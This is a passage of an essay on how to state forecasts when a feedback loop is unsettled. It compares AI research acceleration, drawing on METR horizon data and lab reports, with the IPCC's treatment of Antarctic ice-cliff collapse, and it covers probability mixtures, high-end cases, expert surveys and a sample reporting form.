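Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argues that it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. He is sceptical about the trend without help from AI research, so he does not rule out acceleration from the research loop.

A forecaster from AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed about the data. He said the group's models include a superexponential option mainly for conceptual reasons, because the measurements do little to distinguish it from an exponential one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, reaches the same conclusion. A METR researcher who was a main author of the original time-horizon paper also thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

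The conceptual argument for acceleration is that people have general skills, presumably including planning and noticing their own mistakes, that let them carry out projects of any length. For an AI model that acquired these skills, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one day to two. Hilton doubts that such skills work this way. An AI model better than people at everything also wouldn't necessarily have an infinite time horizon. METR measures how often a model succeeds at each task, not whether it outperforms people, so even a superhuman system could fail more than half of very long projects.

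Hilton is right about how little the data show, but data with so little power to detect a bend also cannot justify a figure as low as 5%. That figure, like AI Futures Project's higher one, comes mostly from beliefs about how skills develop. If doublings became easier and bent the curve upward without any help from AI in research, that acceleration would not be evidence for the research loop, although acceleration from either cause would look the same on a chart.

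### What the laboratories report

AI labs can check for acceleration more directly, because they can compare their progress with an estimate of what it would have been without AI's help. Anthropic's criterion is a sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it can attribute to AI. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that this criterion had not been met.

The calibrated research loop has a product of 0.56, so it would eventually speed up algorithmic progress about 2.3-fold, enough to meet the criterion. Anthropic's finding could mean that the loop is weaker than this or has not yet had its full effect. Meeting the criterion would not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a product of only 0.5 would be enough.

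A sudden doubling in the rate of overall progress should be visible from outside fairly soon. If the index began rising twice as fast in July 2026, it would reach about 177 by the end of the year, just above the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for that date. A smaller or more gradual speed-up would take longer to notice.

Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Like AI's share of the code, Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much research has sped up, and people may let Claude lead projects that matter less or weren't limiting progress.

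In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If the tasks stayed the same across models, these scores are better evidence about research ability than the share of projects an AI system leads. However, the figures are OpenAI's own, and they may miss some progress because a model can improve at several parts of a research task before it completes one.

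## Stating a date when the tests do not settle the matter

The published data on AI progress are compatible with both a weak research loop and a fairly strong one. The cliff loop has failed its tests at Thwaites but could still operate elsewhere in Antarctica. People who plan sea walls or write AI policy still need dates. A forecaster can leave an unsettled loop out and say so, include it with a range of strengths, combine forecasts made with and without it, or describe a separate high-end case.

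Suppose a model without the loop gives a 20% chance that some milestone arrives by 2035, and the same model with the loop gives 70%.

### Leaving the loop out and saying so

The forecaster could publish 20% and add that the model has no such loop. This is accurate, and it suits readers who know enough to adjust the number themselves. But readers often use the number without the warning.

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) reviews how the IPCC has presented fast ice loss. In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave a range for sea level that it considered about 66% likely, and warned that the collapse of parts of Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre. Five regional assessments with no IPCC author on the team used those numbers. Four treated the range as 90% likely, and none interpreted it as the IPCC had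 intended. Four also tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as the reason. The other three teams apparently knew about the problem already, but a less expert reader would not.

A warning is less likely to get lost if it is next to the number and shows how much the loop would change it, such as "20% by 2035, or 70% if the loop is real".

### A range of strengths that includes zero

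In the earlier growth example, the total elasticity could be 0.9 without the loop that the tests leave unsettled, and up to 1.1 with it. The quantity would then reach 1,000 after 7.2 to 14.4 years, with a middle estimate of ten years.

This method suits a loop that certainly exists but has an uncertain strength, such as carbon release from permafrost. It can mislead when people disagree about whether the loop exists. If the loop adds either nothing or 0.2, the middle estimate of ten years is wrong in both cases. A smooth spread of strengths also gives almost no probability to a strength of exactly zero. A reader who sees only the final range of dates can't tell how much of it comes from the loop.

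### Mixing the versions by probability

If the forecaster gives the loop a probability w of being real, the mixed forecast is

chance by 2035 = w × 70% + (1 − w) × 20%

With w at 40%, the forecast is 28% + 12% = 40%. Readers can use that figure directly to compare costs and benefits. Those who disagree about the loop can substitute another w, and each 10-point change in w moves the forecast by 5 points.

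Now suppose researchers observe something three times as likely if the loop is real as if it isn't. The odds that the loop is real rise from 40:60 to 120:60, so its probability rises to 67% and the forecast to 53%.

A test that can raise the forecast must also be able to lower it, and a forecaster who expects the next test to raise the forecast on average should raise it already. Suppose the test comes out positive 60% of the time if the loop is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. A negative result is then half as likely with the loop as without it, and would lower the loop's probability from 40% to 25% and the forecast from 40% to 33%. The forecaster should expect a positive result 36% of the time, and the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is still 40%.

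A mixture can hide how far apart the two versions' dates are. Suppose the version with the loop puts the date between 2030 and 2034, and the version without it between 2050 and 2060. With equal weights, the average date is about 2043, which is outside both ranges. Raising w, the weight on the version with the loop, from 49% to 51% moves the median from about 2050 to about 2034. The forecaster should therefore publish the separate versions along with the mixture.

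Mixing also can't correct for a loop that every version lacks. Aschwanden, Bartholomaus and colleagues make this criticism of the models behind the IPCC's 2021 ice projections in *A roadmap towards credible projections of ice sheet contribution to sea-level*. Twenty-one groups contributed 37 models, but many of the models share methods and omissions. In Greenland, the recorded ice loss followed the 95th percentile of the simulations, so nearly all of them lost too little ice, and averaging them would not remove that error.

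### The IPCC's high-end case

In 2021 the IPCC declined to put a probability on the cliff loop. Its main range for sea level covers only processes it could project with at least medium confidence. For very high emissions it added a low-confidence range, which also draws on DeConto and colleagues' model with cliff collapse and on a survey of ice-sheet experts. The table shows the rise in metres since 1995–2014, with the median followed by the 17th to 83rd percentile range.

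| Basis | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence processes | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) | 1.4 (1.0–1.9) |
| With cliff collapse | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | 3.5 (2.6–4.8) |
| With expert survey | 1.0 (0.7–1.6) | 1.8 (1.2–2.9) |
| Low-confidence range | 0.9 (0.6–1.6) | 2.0 (1.0–4.8) |

The low-confidence range runs from the lowest 17th percentile of any method to the highest 83rd percentile of any method, so its width shows how much the methods disagree. A forecaster who did the same in the 2035 example would publish "20% to 70%" and would not need to choose w.

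The disagreement looks larger when expressed as dates. Sea-level rise is likely to pass 1 m between about 2100 and 2150 if only medium-confidence processes are included. When low-confidence processes are added, at least one method gives a 17% chance of passing 1 m by about 2080.

The top of the range for 2100 comes from the expert survey, and the top for 2150 comes from the cliff model. If the IPCC dropped the cliff model because of the later evidence against it, the top of the 2150 range would fall by almost two metres, but the top of the 2100 range would not change.

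RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* highlights the IPCC's warning that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 "cannot be ruled out". A planner can infer from this that the rise could exceed the main range, but not whether the chance is 1% or 15%. Suppose a taller sea wall costs an extra $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage in the high-end case. The wall is worth building if the chance of that case is above 5%, but the planner can't tell from the warning whether it is.

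Some readers will dismiss such a case, and others will adopt it as a standard. California's 2018 guidance told planners to use the state's high-end case for sea-level rise, which also had no probability attached, wherever they could accept almost no risk. That case was based on a US government scenario of 2.5 m by 2100. The US government later cut its top scenario to 2 m in response to the IPCC's 2021 assessment.

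Readers may also forget that a high-end case applies only under certain conditions. The IPCC produced low-confidence ranges only for low and very high emissions, and found that the extra processes mattered little by 2100 when emissions were low. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that current policies lead to emissions between the two, where no such range exists, even though several of them helped write the IPCC chapter and they defend its approach.

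A high-end case is most useful when a decision can be made in stages. A city can build a sea wall for the main range on foundations strong enough for a taller one, and agree in advance what would trigger the extension. One possible trigger is the collapse of Antarctic ice shelves. The timing of that collapse is central to a separate high-end estimate by van de Wal and colleagues (2022) of up to 1.6 m of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions.

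### Asking experts how much ice will melt

The IPCC's expert survey used structured expert judgement, in which organisers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 experts in two workshops in early 2018, one in Washington and one near London. Each expert gave a median and a 90% range for snowfall, surface melt and ice flow on each ice sheet, at several dates and two levels of warming.

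The experts also answered 16 questions from their field whose answers the organisers could check. Experts scored badly if their 90% ranges contained the right answer much less than 90% of the time. Only eight scored well enough to count in the final result.

The pooled median estimate of sea-level rise from ice loss by 2100 was 26 cm with 2 °C of warming, and the 95th percentile was 81 cm. With 5 °C, the figures were 51 and 178 cm. Adding the other causes of sea-level rise brought the 95th percentile at 5 °C to 238 cm.

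The experts also estimated how likely extreme losses were to occur together. Such estimates matter for any forecast with several undecided loops. If two loops each have a 40% chance of being real and are independent, the chance that both are real is 16%. If they depend on the same unknown fact, that chance could be as high as 40%.

The method has several weaknesses:

- **The test questions.** They show whether experts judge their own uncertainty well on known quantities. An ice-sheet collapse that nobody has observed may be a different matter. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes this objection and adds that experts tend to be overconfident.
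- **The pooling.** The scoring rule that performed best would have counted only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a looser one so that both workshops were represented. Giving everyone equal weight would have made the 90% ranges roughly twice as wide as the two-expert rule did.
- **The tails.** *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* *responses* found, using earlier expert assessments, that projections depended heavily on which probability curve the analyst drew through the experts' answers, especially at the extremes.

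The bigger problem for an undecided loop is that the experts estimated total ice loss, not the probability that cliffs collapse. Bamber and colleagues think the high estimates partly reflect the cliff research of the time. Later studies weakened the case for runaway collapse, but nobody can work out how much to lower the estimates as a result.

### Asking about the loop itself

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about a loop directly. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024. For that to happen, the exponential growth rate would have to triple, for example from tenfold a year to 1,000-fold a year.

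The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which closed most of the gap. High scores on day-long research tasks would have given both groups little new information, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

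The survey was very small, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Effective compute can also accelerate because companies spend more, although both groups thought a rapid acceleration in physical computing power unlikely. The survey's threshold, a threefold acceleration, is also high. At the strength implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the loop would eventually speed up algorithmic progress only 2.3-fold. A loop could bring a forecast date forward by years without meeting the threshold.

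Even so, asking separate questions has clear advantages over asking only for a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, if it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. Nobody can tell how much of that 25% depends on the research loop, so forecasters can't use a new measurement of the loop to update it. A question about acceleration by 2029 can also be scored long before 2050.

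Asking separate questions also shows where people disagree. In METR's pilot, the experts' median probability for each of four extreme effects on society was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration, so they disagreed mainly about the consequences of acceleration.

### A short reporting form

A forecaster should give the dates with the loop on and off, each with a range, and calculate both from the same inputs. Li, DeConto and Pollard (2023), in *Climate model differences contribute deep uncertainty in future Antarctic ice loss*, ran one ice-sheet model with the cliff loop switched on under 36 climate models. The median rise from Antarctica by 2100 was nearly 0.3 m, but the highest was over 1 m.

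Changes to the model also belong on the form, because they can shift the forecast date more than new data does, as they did in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

The forecaster should name a specific observation that would change the weights and write down beforehand how likely it is with and without the loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. That share could also rise because chips got more expensive or training runs got bigger, so a rise would be fairly weak evidence on its own.

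The randomised comparison suggested earlier, between older and newer AI models, would be more informative, and a pilot now exists. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script.

This completed form uses the invented numbers from the 2035 example. In it, the undecided question is whether the AI research loop is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

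| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Loops considered | AI speeds up research; AI revenue pays for more computers; ideas get harder to find |
| Loops omitted | AI revenue pays for more computers (probably makes the date too late) |
| Date with the strong research loop off | 20% by 2035; median 2048 |
| Date with the strong research loop on | 70% by 2035; median 2032 |
| Weight and combined forecast | 40% for the strong loop; 40% by 2035 |
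| Observation that would change the weight | Randomised trials in which each extra point on the capabilities index raises research output by more than 15%. If they find this, 53% by 2035; if they don't, 33% |
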